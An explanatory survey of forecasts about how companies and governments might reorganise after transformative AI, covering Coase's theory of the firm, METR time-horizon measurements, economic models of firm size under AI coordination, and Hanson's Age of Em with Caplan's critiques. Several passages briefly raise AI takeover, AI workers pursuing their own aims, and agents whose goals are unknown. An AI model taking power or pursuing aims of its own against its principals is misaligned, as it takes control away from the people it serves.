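# How companies and states might reorganise after transformative AI: the forecasts and the methods behind them

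## What is being forecast, and the ideas the forecasts rest on

Economists, political theorists, AI researchers and forecasters have tried to work out how human institutions would change if artificial intelligence (AI) could do most of the work that people do now. They ask who would run companies and how large companies would grow. They also ask what governments would do, whether governments would still need their citizens' taxes and cooperation, and which states would gain power over others. Their answers differ widely, and much of the difference comes from what each writer means by advanced AI and from a few assumptions that writers often leave unstated.

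### Transformative AI, AGI and superintelligence

Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do any intellectual task a human can do. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. "Transformative" describes an effect, while the other two terms describe abilities, and either can occur without the other. An AGI might change little for years if running it cost more than a human salary, or if the law kept it out of hospitals and courts. A system well short of AGI could transform the economy if it were good at economically important tasks.

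Forecasts also differ in how capable they require AI to be. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, focuses on AI that can stand in for human researchers. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, a blog essay by a writer who doubts most talk of imminent upheaval, sets a much higher threshold. It requires software that matches people at nearly everything, including judgement and taste, robots that come close to matching people at physical work, and big advances in materials and manufacturing. Anyone who compares the dates in the two works without noticing this will overestimate how much they disagree. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz similarly complains that people arguing over AI "timelines" often have different milestones in mind.

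The underlying idea is older than these terms. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a cleverer one. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, popularised the word "singularity" in a 1993 essay. He used it for the point after which minds greater than ours drive events and our models of the future stop working.

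In its strongest form, Vinge's idea would make forecasting institutions pointless. People who forecast them anyway are betting that some things will carry over, for example that resources will still be scarce, or that anyone who delegates a task will still have to worry about how the delegate will do it. These bets come from a few ideas about human organisations.

### Firms, agents and states

In a 1937 essay, the British economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if prices can coordinate people. A café owner who negotiated a price every morning for each cup of coffee made and each table wiped would spend the day finding people, haggling, writing contracts and checking the work. These are transaction costs, the costs of using a market. To avoid them, the owner hires a barista, pays by the hour and, within limits, tells the barista what to do. The same owner probably buys croissants from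 a bakery, because baking them would be more trouble than ordering them.

In Coase's account, a firm takes on activities until organising one more internally costs as much as buying it from outside. Internal costs rise as the firm grows, largely because each manager can directly supervise only so many people (the manager's span of control), information gets lost on its way up, and a bad decision at the top does more damage. Coordination ability is how well workers, human or AI, maintain output per head as their organisation grows.

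AI could lower both of the costs that Coase's rule compares. An AI agent, a system that uses tools and acts on its own to pursue a goal over many steps, could find suppliers, negotiate and check deliveries at very little cost. That would favour small firms that buy in most of what they need. An AI manager that could read every document in a company might oversee thousands of workers, which would favour very large firms. Coase's rule does not determine which cost would fall further. The extreme case is the fully automated firm, in which AI does all the work and all the management, whoever owns it. The limits of human managers would no longer apply to such a firm, though other limits may take their place.

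The principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your aims and not their own. Economists call you the principal and whoever acts for you, human or not, the agent. Suppose an estate agent takes a 2 per cent commission on a house sale. If another month of viewings would add £10,000 to the price, the seller would gain £9,800 and the agent £200, so the agent has good reason to recommend accepting the current offer. Shareholders face the same problem with executives, which adds to the cost of running a firm, and rulers face it with officials and soldiers. In politics it sometimes protects people, because a ruler whose soldiers might refuse an order has to be careful about which orders to give. A perfectly obedient AI workforce would solve the problem but also remove that protection. If the AI workforce had its own aims, the problem would be worse than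 it is with people, since the AI might be cleverer than the principal.

State capacity is a government's ability to raise money, enforce rules and carry out its decisions. A law on clean restaurant kitchens can work in a country where trained inspectors visit, report honestly and close the worst places, but the same law changes nothing in a country with only four inspectors, all of whom take bribes. AI could plausibly do the work of many of the inspectors the second country lacks. The source of a government's money also matters. A rentier state lives on income from a resource, typically oil, and depends little on taxing its citizens, so it has less reason to bargain with them. A central question for political theorists is whether income from AI would have the same effect.

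### Predictions, conditional forecasts and scenarios

A prediction is a claim that something will happen, preferably by a given date, and it can later be checked against events. In 2005 the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted that the singularity would come in 2045. The writer at Second Thoughts is less specific, saying there is a strong case that AI of the kind described above will arrive within 50 years, and perhaps much sooner.

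A conditional forecast has the form "if AI can do X, then Y will probably follow". For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if the combined research effort of AI systems comes to rival that of human researchers, a century's worth of technological progress will probably follow in less than a decade. They also think this condition is fairly likely to be met soon, but that is a separate claim. Nearly all forecasts about firms and states are conditional. Such a forecast can be right without giving a date, but nobody can check it until its condition is met, and by then it may be of little use.

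A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future, usually without a probability. In the Second Thoughts essay, for example, ten thousand robots land on the asteroid Ceres in 2055 and start building more robots. They double in number every year for ten years and then every six months, and by 2075 there are ten trillion of them, along with ten trillion digital minds doing research. The author does not expect this to happen, and writes that reality will be "much more complicated and clever and stupid". The story is meant to answer the objection that regulation, worries about jobs and other bottlenecks would hold AI back, since on Ceres no permits are needed and nobody has a job to lose.

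A scenario can serve that purpose without being likely. But adding detail makes a story more convincing and less probable. If a story has ten steps, and each has a four-in-five chance given the ones before it, the whole story has about a one-in-nine chance of happening as told. Careful scenario writers therefore add signposts, which are observable events that would show which scenario or theory is coming true.

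### Three assumptions that divide the forecasts

Forecasts differ most over whether AI does what its owners want, how fast it improves, and how many actors have it.

Alignment is the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. MacAskill and Moorhouse disagree with what they describe as a common view among those who expect superintelligence, that the outcome depends entirely on alignment: if it fails, humanity loses power permanently, and if it succeeds, AI solves the remaining problems. For forecasting institutions, they seem to be right, because the people who control an aligned superintelligence could use it to take over. They count this among the main dangers, along with takeover by AI. Alignment could also partly succeed, so that AI mostly follows instructions but needs checking. Firms would then still pay for supervisors and audits, and the cost of supervision would still limit how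 large they could usefully become.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give the arithmetic behind forecasts of fast progress. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold, which together allow 25 times as many AI workers each year. If AI and human researchers each supply one unit of effort at parity, then a year later humans supply 1.04 units and AI supplies 25, raising the total from 2 to about 26. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is too low, since developers could also make each AI worker smarter. But the calculation assumes that the trends continue up to parity and beyond, and research requires more than thinking. They expect slower progress in fields that need expensive or slow experiments, such as drug development.

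The speed of change matters to institutions because people and their timetables do not speed up with the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if the events of the past century had happened ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. If the change takes several decades, companies and ministries can adapt by trial and error.

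Opinion among people who follow AI closely has moved towards the fast view. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027, which Mowshowitz thinks somewhat less likely than not. Many changed their view because of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported METR's conclusion that AI development at Anthropic, a leading AI company, was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly with the help of AI. Outsiders have trouble judging the finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

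How many actors have advanced AI depends partly on the speed of progress. At ten times the usual pace, a six-month lead is worth five years of ordinary progress, so a company or country slightly ahead might end up far ahead if its rivals cannot catch up by buying, copying or stealing the technology. The usual reasoning about competition and the balance of power still applies to some extent if a dozen companies in several countries have comparable systems, but very little if only one company has them. This is why MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to spread data centres and chip production across democratic countries, and want many parties to keep access to the best models.

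### Where AI stands in December 2026

METR tracks progress by the length of the tasks that AI can finish. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models had reached a "time horizon" of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Early in 2025 the best figure was about an hour. AI does less well on tasks where success can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR's staff asked models to design new tests for AI and judged none of the designs useful. It also reported that the newest models were rated "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year before.

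A model's time horizon is the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure at METR. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, or estimates how long they would take, and then runs each model on the same tasks. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time, and the horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. A model with a 27-hour horizon may finish a task of that length far sooner than a person would, but it fails about half of such tasks.

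Estimates for long tasks are uncertain. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, it estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729, and it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The revision also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Equal multiples of task length also do not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, while difficulty climbs steadily after that. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

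For the question of who would run a company, the bigger doubt is whether the test tasks resemble a company's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by October agents were completing 46 per cent of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. That implies a time horizon about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. Still, OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months, which is fast, and Naam's argument is more about how far practical ability lags behind benchmarks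 than about whether it is improving.

### The kinds of evidence

Writers use several methods to get from these starting points to their forecasts. Economists build models of how large firms become and how fast economies grow, and the conclusions follow strictly, but only from the modeller's assumptions. Others ask how anyone would manage a company of digital workers when it can copy them in seconds. Political theorists ask what has led states to treat their citizens well, and historians look for parallels in earlier technological revolutions. Scenario writers and participants in crisis exercises look for consequences that a model would miss. Experts give numerical estimates based on their own judgement, and the record of past long-range forecasts gives some idea of how far to trust them. Some researchers set up small organisations consisting only of AI agents and watch what goes wrong, while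 others study companies and governments that already use AI heavily. These experiments and observations come closest to ordinary data, but they concern today's AI, which is less capable than most forecasters assume future AI will be.

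## Economic models of how large firms become

Coase's rule leaves open whether AI would make firms larger or smaller, because AI could lower both the cost of organising work inside a firm and the cost of buying it outside. Several economists have modelled the question, and their answers range from one giant firm that supplies an entire market to one person who directs many AI agents. Most of the disagreement comes from a single assumption in each model about coordination, learning or checking.

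The fullest treatment of firm size is *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) by Imas, Koh and Legg, who all work at Google DeepMind. They stress that their results follow from assumptions and are not forecasts.

### Competence and coordination

Imas and colleagues separate coordination ability from competence, or skill at particular tasks such as coding or writing. A more competent workforce produces more at any size of firm, but coordination gets harder as the firm grows. Two people who build and document a piece of software can keep the whole design in their heads and fix mismatches as they arise. Twenty people on the same job spend more time in meetings, lose details when they hand work over, and start pursuing their own subteam's goals.

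In the paper's main example, output per worker in a firm of m workers is

L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^c × 1/(1 + m)

where L is competence and c is the workers' average coordination ability. The exponential term is the gain from dividing work more finely, which is steep for a small firm and then levels off. The term (1 + m)^c is the gain from building on colleagues' work, and 1/(1 + m) is the loss from spreading attention over more colleagues. When c is below 1, the loss of attention outweighs the gain from colleagues. A growing firm then relies on the division of labour to keep output per worker rising, and that gain eventually runs out.

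The formula for the best size follows from this. A small increase in m raises output per worker in proportion to 1.75/(1 + m)² through the division of labour, and lowers it in proportion to (1 − c)/(1 + m) through worse coordination. The two effects balance at

m* = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1

The best firm size is 6 workers when c is 0.75, about 16 when c is 0.9, and 174 when c is 0.99. When c is 1 or above, output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows, so there is no best size and the firm expands until it runs out of customers. Doubling everyone's skill doubles output but doesn't change the best size, because competence does not appear in the formula.

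The value 1.75 has no empirical basis, and Imas and colleagues concede that the equation is a little "ad hoc". Their general results require only a curve of roughly this shape, so the figure of 174 matters much less than how the best size rises as c approaches 1.

### An economy of fourteen people

The example has six coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six writers with the reverse scores. All twelve have a coordination ability of 0.75. Two coordinators score 1 at both tasks but 0.97 at coordination. Imas and colleagues calculate a firm's competence with a harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either skill is low, so a coder working alone has a competence of 1.8. Six coders in one firm produce 5.0 units each, against 3.6 if they work separately. Twelve coders would produce more in two firms of six than in one firm of twelve.

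Mixing the two kinds of specialist helps far more. A firm with three coders and three writers averages 5 at both tasks, which gives it a competence of 5 and raises output to 13.8 units per worker, although no worker's skills have improved. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence", and it is why they think an AI could outscore the average person on every test and still do worse than teams of people.

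A coordinator is the worst worker in this economy on any individual test. But adding one to a firm of six specialists raises average coordination ability enough to make seven the best size, and increases the firm's output from about 83 units to 91. Coordinators earn 2.41 and specialists earn 4.15. A coordinator would earn 0.70 working alone, and staying out of production would be worth 0.25.

### Four kinds of advanced AI

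In the example, AI is a worker that any firm can copy without limit, at a cost of 1 per copy. Firms sell into a deep market, where buyers will take any quantity at a steady price, and a niche market, where buyers will take at most 200 units. The outcome depends on which abilities the AI has.

"Minimal AGI" matches the average person's competence and coordination. In the model, the best size for an all-AI firm is about seven copies, and human teams survive because they combine different skills. All fourteen people keep their jobs, but specialists' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90 and coordinators' from 2.41 to 1.30. The human teams are as productive as before but earn less because AI has lowered the price of what they sell. How much worse off they are depends on what share of their spending goes on things that AI has also made cheaper.

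"Supercompetent" AI is better than every human at both tasks but no better at coordinating than before. AI firms still have about seven copies of the AI each. Specialists move to the niche market and earn 0.39. Coordinators join AI firms and earn 0.48, because good coordination is worth more when workers are very productive.

"Supercooperative" AI has a coordination ability above 1 without being better than the best humans at every task. In the limit of a very large market, one giant AI firm takes over the deep market. The niche market is too small for AI's coordination advantage to matter, so human and mixed firms survive there. Specialists keep their jobs, but some coordinators lose theirs.

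Imas and colleagues use "artificial superintelligence" only for AI that beats every human at everything and also has a coordination ability above 1. One firm again supplies the deep market and the coordinators are out of work, but specialists still find jobs in the niche market at wages low enough to compete with the cost of compute. This result holds only near the threshold, and they do not work out what would happen to human jobs if superintelligence kept improving.

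### Why firms might shrink and then jump in size

Firms can shrink when AI becomes more competent but no better at coordinating. Greater competence doesn't change the best firm size for a given mix of workers, but it changes the mix by leading firms to replace people with AI. Suppose a firm's people have a coordination ability of 0.9, and it replaces half of them with AI copies that are more competent but have a coordination ability of only 0.7. The average falls to 0.8, and the best size falls from about 16 to about 8. Imas and colleagues think AI is roughly like this today, competent but poor at coordinating, so they expect firms to shrink at first.

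Once AI coordinates better than people, the effect reverses and reinforces itself. Larger firms gain more from good coordination, so they replace more people with AI, which raises average coordination and makes a still larger firm worthwhile. Above a coordination ability of 1, splitting production between firms only loses the advantage of scale. At 1.1, for example, a very large firm can double its output while raising its costs by about 88 per cent.

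Imas and colleagues prove that production concentrates as the market grows without limit, but they say this does not establish a jump in a finite market. Just past the threshold, the advantage of scale is slight. At a coordination ability of 1.01, doubling output still raises costs by about 98.6 per cent, so a firm would have to be enormous to undercut smaller rivals. Imas and colleagues also list regulation, competition among AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts as likely to prevent a runaway firm in practice.

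If AI coordination kept improving after that, the giant firm would shrink again, at least in number of workers. Each copy would produce more, but customers would buy only so much, so fewer copies could supply the whole market.

Jobs can disappear suddenly even if no giant firm forms. Imas and colleagues show this by raising the value of people's outside option to 1. When AI skills improve inside a mixed firm, the firm replaces its specialists gradually. But when people work in separate human-only firms and AI coordination improves, all twelve specialists lose their jobs at once when coordination ability reaches about 0.85, because AI-only firms then become cheaper than human-only ones.

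In firms that employ both people and AI, a person with the same abilities as an AI copy earns what a copy costs. The person earns more for each ability in which they are better than the copy and less for each in which they are worse. In one of the paper's illustrations, AI is twice as productive as people at every task but coordinates worse, and people will not work for less than 0.6. When AI's coordination ability is 0.8 and people's is 0.95, the first person to join an all-AI firm is worth about 0.64 to it, so the firm hires them. When AI's coordination ability rises to 0.9, the same person is worth about 0.58 and the firm hires nobody, even though people still coordinate better.

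Coordinators' pay can also rise before it falls. Larger firms depend more on coordination, so early improvements in AI can make good coordinators more valuable. When Imas and colleagues held the make-up of firms fixed in a simulation, coordinators' pay fell throughout, so the temporary rise came entirely from firms reorganising.

### Learning and breadth

Firms could also grow very large without supercooperative AI. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) observe that the usual limits on firms seem to come from the limits of people. People pass on knowledge slowly and need someone to check that they are working, while AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers can in principle train them not to shirk. The chapter surveys open questions and does not build a full model. It is also not independent of the work on supercooperative AI, because Koh is an author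 of both.

The first mechanism Hadfield and Koh describe is a feedback loop. AI agents generate data as they work, the firm uses the data to improve them, and every copy gets the improvement. The cost of producing one more unit falls as the firm produces more, so the firm that is ahead tends to pull further ahead. Firms already learn from experience, but what human employees learn saturates and is hard to copy from one to the next.

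The other mechanism makes firms broader. If an agent that has learned one trade is also good at others, and AI lowers the cost of keeping many capabilities in one firm, firms can enter new industries. Hadfield and Koh draw on a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh (2023), in which firms merge and split to combine or separate their capabilities. As the costs of breadth fall, the economy in that model switches suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that span many industries. Hadfield and Koh point out that large firms do not necessarily have market power, and that market power does not necessarily harm consumers.

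The feedback loop favours whichever company keeps the data. A logistics company benefits if it runs its own agents and learns from them. If it rents agents from an AI developer that learns from every customer, the developer could grow while the logistics industry stays fragmented. Hadfield and Koh also stress that nobody can be sure what goals today's agents are pursuing. If firms have to monitor their agents as they monitor employees, some of the old limits on firm size will return.

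### Decisions and checks that need a person

Other models reach different results because they assume some work remains for people. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, studies how many workers one manager can supervise when each worker takes some of the manager's time. AI reduces the time spent on routine tasks, such as tracking progress and drafting reports, but may be unable to reduce the time needed for consequential decisions that are hard to test beforehand. In a newsroom, for example, AI can draft the routine stories, but an editor still has to decide whether to run a contested one.

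In Farach's illustration, each worker initially takes 30 per cent of a manager's time, so a manager can supervise about 3 workers. If that share cannot fall below 6 per cent, this span of control rises towards a ceiling of about 17 as the firm adds AI. Without this floor, the span rises without limit. With a moderate amount of AI, it is about 12 with the floor and 37 without it. With ten times as much AI, it is about 16 with the floor and 337 without it. By the same formulas, a firm with 10,000 workers would need about 4,300 managers in eight layers at the initial span, and about 640 in four layers at the ceiling.

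The floor limits how flat the firm can become but not how large, since the firm can always hire more managers. If there is no floor and skilled managers gain more from AI, the pay gap between them and less skilled managers keeps growing. If every manager faces the same floor, the gap opens and later closes, because all managers end up with the same span. In September 2026, Farach withdrew the claim, made in an earlier version of the paper, that a floor would leave its main conclusions qualitatively unchanged.

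Farach, who works at Microsoft, says the floors are assumptions that nobody has estimated. The closest evidence is a benchmark of AI judgement in software and research projects. Models chose correctly 62 per cent of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, and 21 per cent when it would emerge only after much more work. These results show that such decisions are hard for current AI, but not that they will always need a person, and training raised the models' scores.

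Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, also derive flatter hierarchies and wider spans of control, but without relying on a result about coordination. They compare the cost of a person and an AI for each job, including the cost of mistakes, and assume that the cost of AI rises no faster with skill than human pay does. Highly skilled managers then become candidates for replacement because they are expensive.

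Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the bottleneck is checking work. The cost of automating a task falls with cheaper computing and more data, while the cost of checking the result depends on the time of experienced people. For example, a director who has 40 hours a week and needs 15 minutes to check each piece of work can vouch for 160 pieces a week, whether the agents produce 200 or 200,000. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to take the form of a "sandwich", in which people set the aims, agents carry them out, and people check the results and accept liability for them. Middle managers who passed information between the top and the bottom would have little left to do, and the firm "may collapse to a single Director" with a swarm of agents.

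The step from costly checking to tiny firms is weaker than the rest of the argument. Catalini and colleagues describe a collapse in the firm's minimum efficient scale, the smallest size at which it can produce as cheaply as anyone. That would let tiny firms survive, but large ones could still grow by employing more checkers. The paper's account of liability even implies an advantage for large firms, because customers will want a supplier that can pay when an agent makes an expensive mistake, and a one-person firm usually can't.

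Checking remains a bottleneck only if people keep doing it. Catalini and colleagues doubt that AI can take over, since an AI checker built like the AI worker is likely to miss the same errors. They also expect good human checkers to become scarcer as AI does the junior work that used to train them. Their bigger worry is that firms will release unchecked work, which is profitable if a firm pays little of the cost when its agents cause harm. Checking would then no longer limit how much one director can run.

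### Cheaper markets

All of these arguments are about the inside of the firm. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues look at dealings between firms, where AI agents could make transaction costs very low. An agent can ask hundreds of suppliers for quotes at once and keep monitoring the one it picks. They therefore expect large shifts in what firms make themselves and what they buy, but they do not give a formula for firm size.

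AI may lower both the cost of buying a service and the cost of managing the work in-house, and a company should outsource only if buying ends up cheaper. Suppose a company runs its own payroll because this costs 10, while buying the service would cost 15, including the cost of finding and supervising a provider. If AI cuts the in-house cost to 5 and the cost of buying to 3, the company should outsource, but if the cost of buying falls only to 6, it should keep payroll in-house.

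Shahidi and colleagues also give reasons why markets might improve less than expected. If everyone's agent contacts every seller, sellers will be swamped, and some will respond by making their prices harder to compare. An agent also has to know what its principal wants. A person selling a house mostly wants a high price quickly, while a buyer cares about schools, noise, commuting and much else, so selling is easier to delegate. The same reasoning suggests that firms will outsource work they can specify in a few lines before work whose quality they can judge only when they see it.

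Shahidi and colleagues explicitly set superintelligence aside and describe capable assistants that work for people and firms. Their argument is therefore most relevant to the years before the giant firms that Imas and colleagues describe could appear. Much more capable AI might improve markets further, but it might also run a large organisation so well that the organisation would gain little by buying from outside.

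Imas and colleagues' model leaves out trade between firms. In their example, a coder and a writer can combine their skills only by joining the same firm. If contracts were nearly free, the two could work as freelancers on the same product and gain much of the benefit without an employer. The model shows that large groups of AI workers might cooperate productively, but not that one company would own the whole group.

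In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) try to predict which kinds of business would break up. They begin with the cost of connecting suppliers. Linking each of 50 suppliers to every other means maintaining 1,225 custom links, but only 50 are needed if all the suppliers use one shared protocol. They expect this saving to produce an "hourglass": a personalised interface for the user at the top, a thin layer of shared standards in the middle, and a market of specialised agents at the bottom.

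The hourglass structure also works only if checking suppliers' work stays cheap. For most tasks, a firm can reuse the same tests on each supplier's work. But if the suppliers' results have to agree with one another, someone has to compare them in pairs, and the cost grows with the square of the number of suppliers. Klein and Wieczorek therefore expect the structure to work for research or sales, where a person can review a result and undo it, and to fail for systems such as a bank's core ledger.

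The prediction that firms would get smaller depends on how quickly knowledge goes out of date, because the departments of a large company could use the shared protocol too. In law, medicine or software, where knowledge changes quickly, a specialist can use the same up-to-date knowledge to serve hundreds of clients, while a company that does everything in-house has to keep up in every field by itself. In logistics, manufacturing and routine transactions, where good practice changes slowly, AI mostly makes large organisations easier to run. Klein and Wieczorek predict that firms will consolidate in the slow fields and break up in the fast ones, with a few very large companies running the standards that connect them.

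Klein and Wieczorek make this part of the argument in words, and their equations do not include the rate at which knowledge ages. They also founded a company that sells infrastructure for this kind of business. Not all of their own points favour buying. AI makes it cheap to write small, disposable programs, so a firm might build its own software instead of subscribing to a package. A specialist that spreads its costs over hundreds of clients also has a reason to seek thousands, and so to become a large firm.

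### Measurements that would separate the models

The table gives the assumption that each result needs most, and a measurement that would test it.

| Model | Assumption | Result | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imas and colleagues | AI coordination ability can pass 1 | One giant AI firm in a very large market | Growth in output as a team adds identical AI copies |
| Hadfield and Koh | Firms keep what their agents learn | A few large, broad firms | Whether unit costs fall with a firm's own experience, among firms using the same AI |
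| Farach | Some decisions always take a manager's time | Spans of control level off | Review time per subordinate after AI takes over routine supervision |
| Catalini and colleagues | Checking stays slow and human | Perhaps one director and a swarm of agents | Human checking time per piece of work, and whether AI checkers miss the same errors |
| Shahidi and colleagues | Market costs fall further than management costs | More buying, less making | Bought-in goods and services as a share of sales |
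| Klein and Wieczorek | Specialists keep up with changing knowledge more cheaply | Large firms in slow fields, small ones in fast fields | Trends in firm size by field, and the cost of adding one more supplier |

Counting employees would do little to show which model is right. Recent data on flatter firms fit nearly all of them, and a company with three staff and a billion dollars' worth of AI agents could have a very large output. That company would fit the predictions of both Catalini and colleagues, who count only people, and Imas and colleagues, who count people and AI copies together and want researchers to track spending on AI alongside payroll. Purchases from other firms are more informative. If AI mainly improves coordination inside firms, companies should buy less from other firms per dollar of sales. If it mainly lowers the cost of using markets, they should buy more.

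The most direct test is to add copies of the same AI to a task, give each a fixed amount of compute, and measure how fast output grows. Imas and colleagues cite an estimate by Ord (2026) that the output of a team of agents grows as the team's size raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. In their formula, that power corresponds to coordination ability, and values in this range would make the best size for an all-AI firm between two and four agents. The estimate leaves out the value of finishing sooner, which is a main reason to use many agents, so it probably understates the value of teams.

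The test becomes less informative as AI improves, because small differences in coordination ability greatly change the best firm size near the threshold. If researchers measured a coordination ability of 0.97, give or take 0.03, the best size could be 28 workers or have no limit. Imas and colleagues warn that an economy close to the threshold could reorganise after an improvement too small to show up on any benchmark.

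## Reasoning from the properties of copyable workers

Imas and colleagues describe an AI worker with a few numbers, such as its skill at each task and its coordination ability. Other writers start from the fact that anyone with enough computers can copy software. They imagine software as able as a good employee, list the ways it would differ from a person, and apply ordinary economics and social science to each difference. For example, a person takes about twenty years to raise and train, while a second copy of a trained AI worker needs only hardware to run on. An economist can infer a good deal about pay from that difference without knowing how the software works.

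A short list of properties leaves many questions open, such as whether the copies obey. Writers have to answer these with further assumptions, which readers can easily mistake for consequences of copying.

### The Age of Em

The economist Robin Hanson has taken the method furthest, in *The Age of Em* (2016). He assumes that engineers can scan a human brain and run a model with the same connections on a fast computer. The result, an "em" (short for emulation), has the habits and skills of the person scanned. Hanson also assumes that nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them beyond limited tweaks, that other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive, and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated. He then uses the standard view in each relevant field to predict what would follow, on subjects from wages to the cooling of buildings. Where no answer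 is clearly the most likely, he tends to pick the simplest.

If workers can be copied, competition should push wages very low. Alexander (2016), in *Book Review*, gives the example of Google filling a thousand programming jobs with copies of one excellent programmer. As long as programmers earn more than they cost to run, someone can profit by making another copy, so pay falls towards the cost of the hardware. Hanson estimates that nearly all wages will be within about a factor of four of that cost once a thousand people's ems are competing for jobs and engineers have found a thousand useful tweaks. Competition between different people's ems matters because copies of one uniquely skilled person could agree to limit their numbers and keep their pay high. Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan, and expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive clans.

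Copying also changes the working day. An em that works 12 hours in every 24 uses a full day of hardware for half a day's work. An employer can instead copy a rested em each morning and delete the copy in the evening. Hanson calls these copies "spurs". He puts the saving at a factor of two or three and expects spurs to do most of the work, although whatever a spur learns during the day is lost.

Ems can run at different speeds, and the cost of running one is roughly proportional to its speed. In Hanson's forecast, the typical working em runs a thousand times faster than a person. A signal takes a ten-thousandth of a second to travel 15 kilometres and back, which feels like a tenth of a second to such an em. Ems who need to meet without noticeable delays must therefore live close together, so Hanson predicts a few big, dense city-states, with cooling pipes filling about half their volume.

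Firms would be larger and better managed than ours, with higher market shares and lower markups. Managers could run faster than their staff, and a manager running four times as fast would have four times as long for each worker. Farach's minimum time for decisions would matter much less to a manager who could pay to run faster. Clans would handle finance, liability and pay bargaining for their members. Hanson expects clans to buy stakes in firms, which would give the two more reason to trust each other.

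In government, one vote per em would work badly, presumably because a clan could win elections by making more copies, and weighting votes by how fast each em runs would require intrusive monitoring. Strong central rulers would become more practical, because a ruler could run faster than other ems and put spurs in sensitive posts. A ruler could reassure a suspicious citizen by using what Hanson calls a "safe". Each would put a copy into a sealed space, where the ruler's copy would reveal the secret plans, and only a yes or no from the citizen's copy would come out. Hanson also expects shifting coalitions of clans to dominate the politics of cities and firms, with a lot of resources going into lobbying.

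Biological humans could no longer earn wages. They would initially own the wealth from which the em economy grew, and Hanson hopes that ems would treat them as we treat retirees, whom we rarely rob or kill.

### Reviewers' objections and Hanson's replies

Hanson often reasons that ems will behave as people do in similar circumstances. His colleague Bryan Caplan objects that this reasoning fails if employers choose unusual people to copy. In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan expects them to choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. On the blog Econlib (2016), he added that if employers also treated these copies as slaves, at least 90 per cent of the details in Hanson's book would be wrong.

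Hanson, in *Caplan on Age of Em*, replies that working hours have varied enormously among people we still understand. Men in the United States, France and Germany averaged 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850. Hanson also challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book, and Caplan judged 80 per cent of the content wrong. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson counted 63 per cent wrong from Caplan's own list and attributed half of that to Caplan taking "robot-like" very literally. Even on Hanson's count, much of the detail depends on who gets copied, which no standard theory covers.

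Hanson argues that enslaving ems would bring little profit, because a slave owner gains only the difference between what a worker would earn and what the worker costs to keep, and for ems the two are nearly equal. Caplan answers that slaves can't quit, so their owners can use threats that would drive free workers away. He gives the example of Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution if they failed. Hanson thinks pain motivates only routine physical work, and that the most productive people today are motivated by other things. The historical evidence is also disputed, and Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, found some statements in Hanson's summary of it "simply wrong".

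Caplan also disputes Hanson's claim that the economy would double every month. Hanson's main evidence is a 3D printer that can print half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could copy itself in about five weeks. Caplan expects planning rules, scarce materials and any task that ems do badly to slow everything down, and would be amazed if ems even doubled today's growth rate. Hanson replies that growth has jumped enormously twice before, with farming and with industry, despite obstacles of this kind. But a printer that copies itself in a laboratory does not have to obtain land, power and permits, so the five-week figure shows only how fast growth could be without those constraints.

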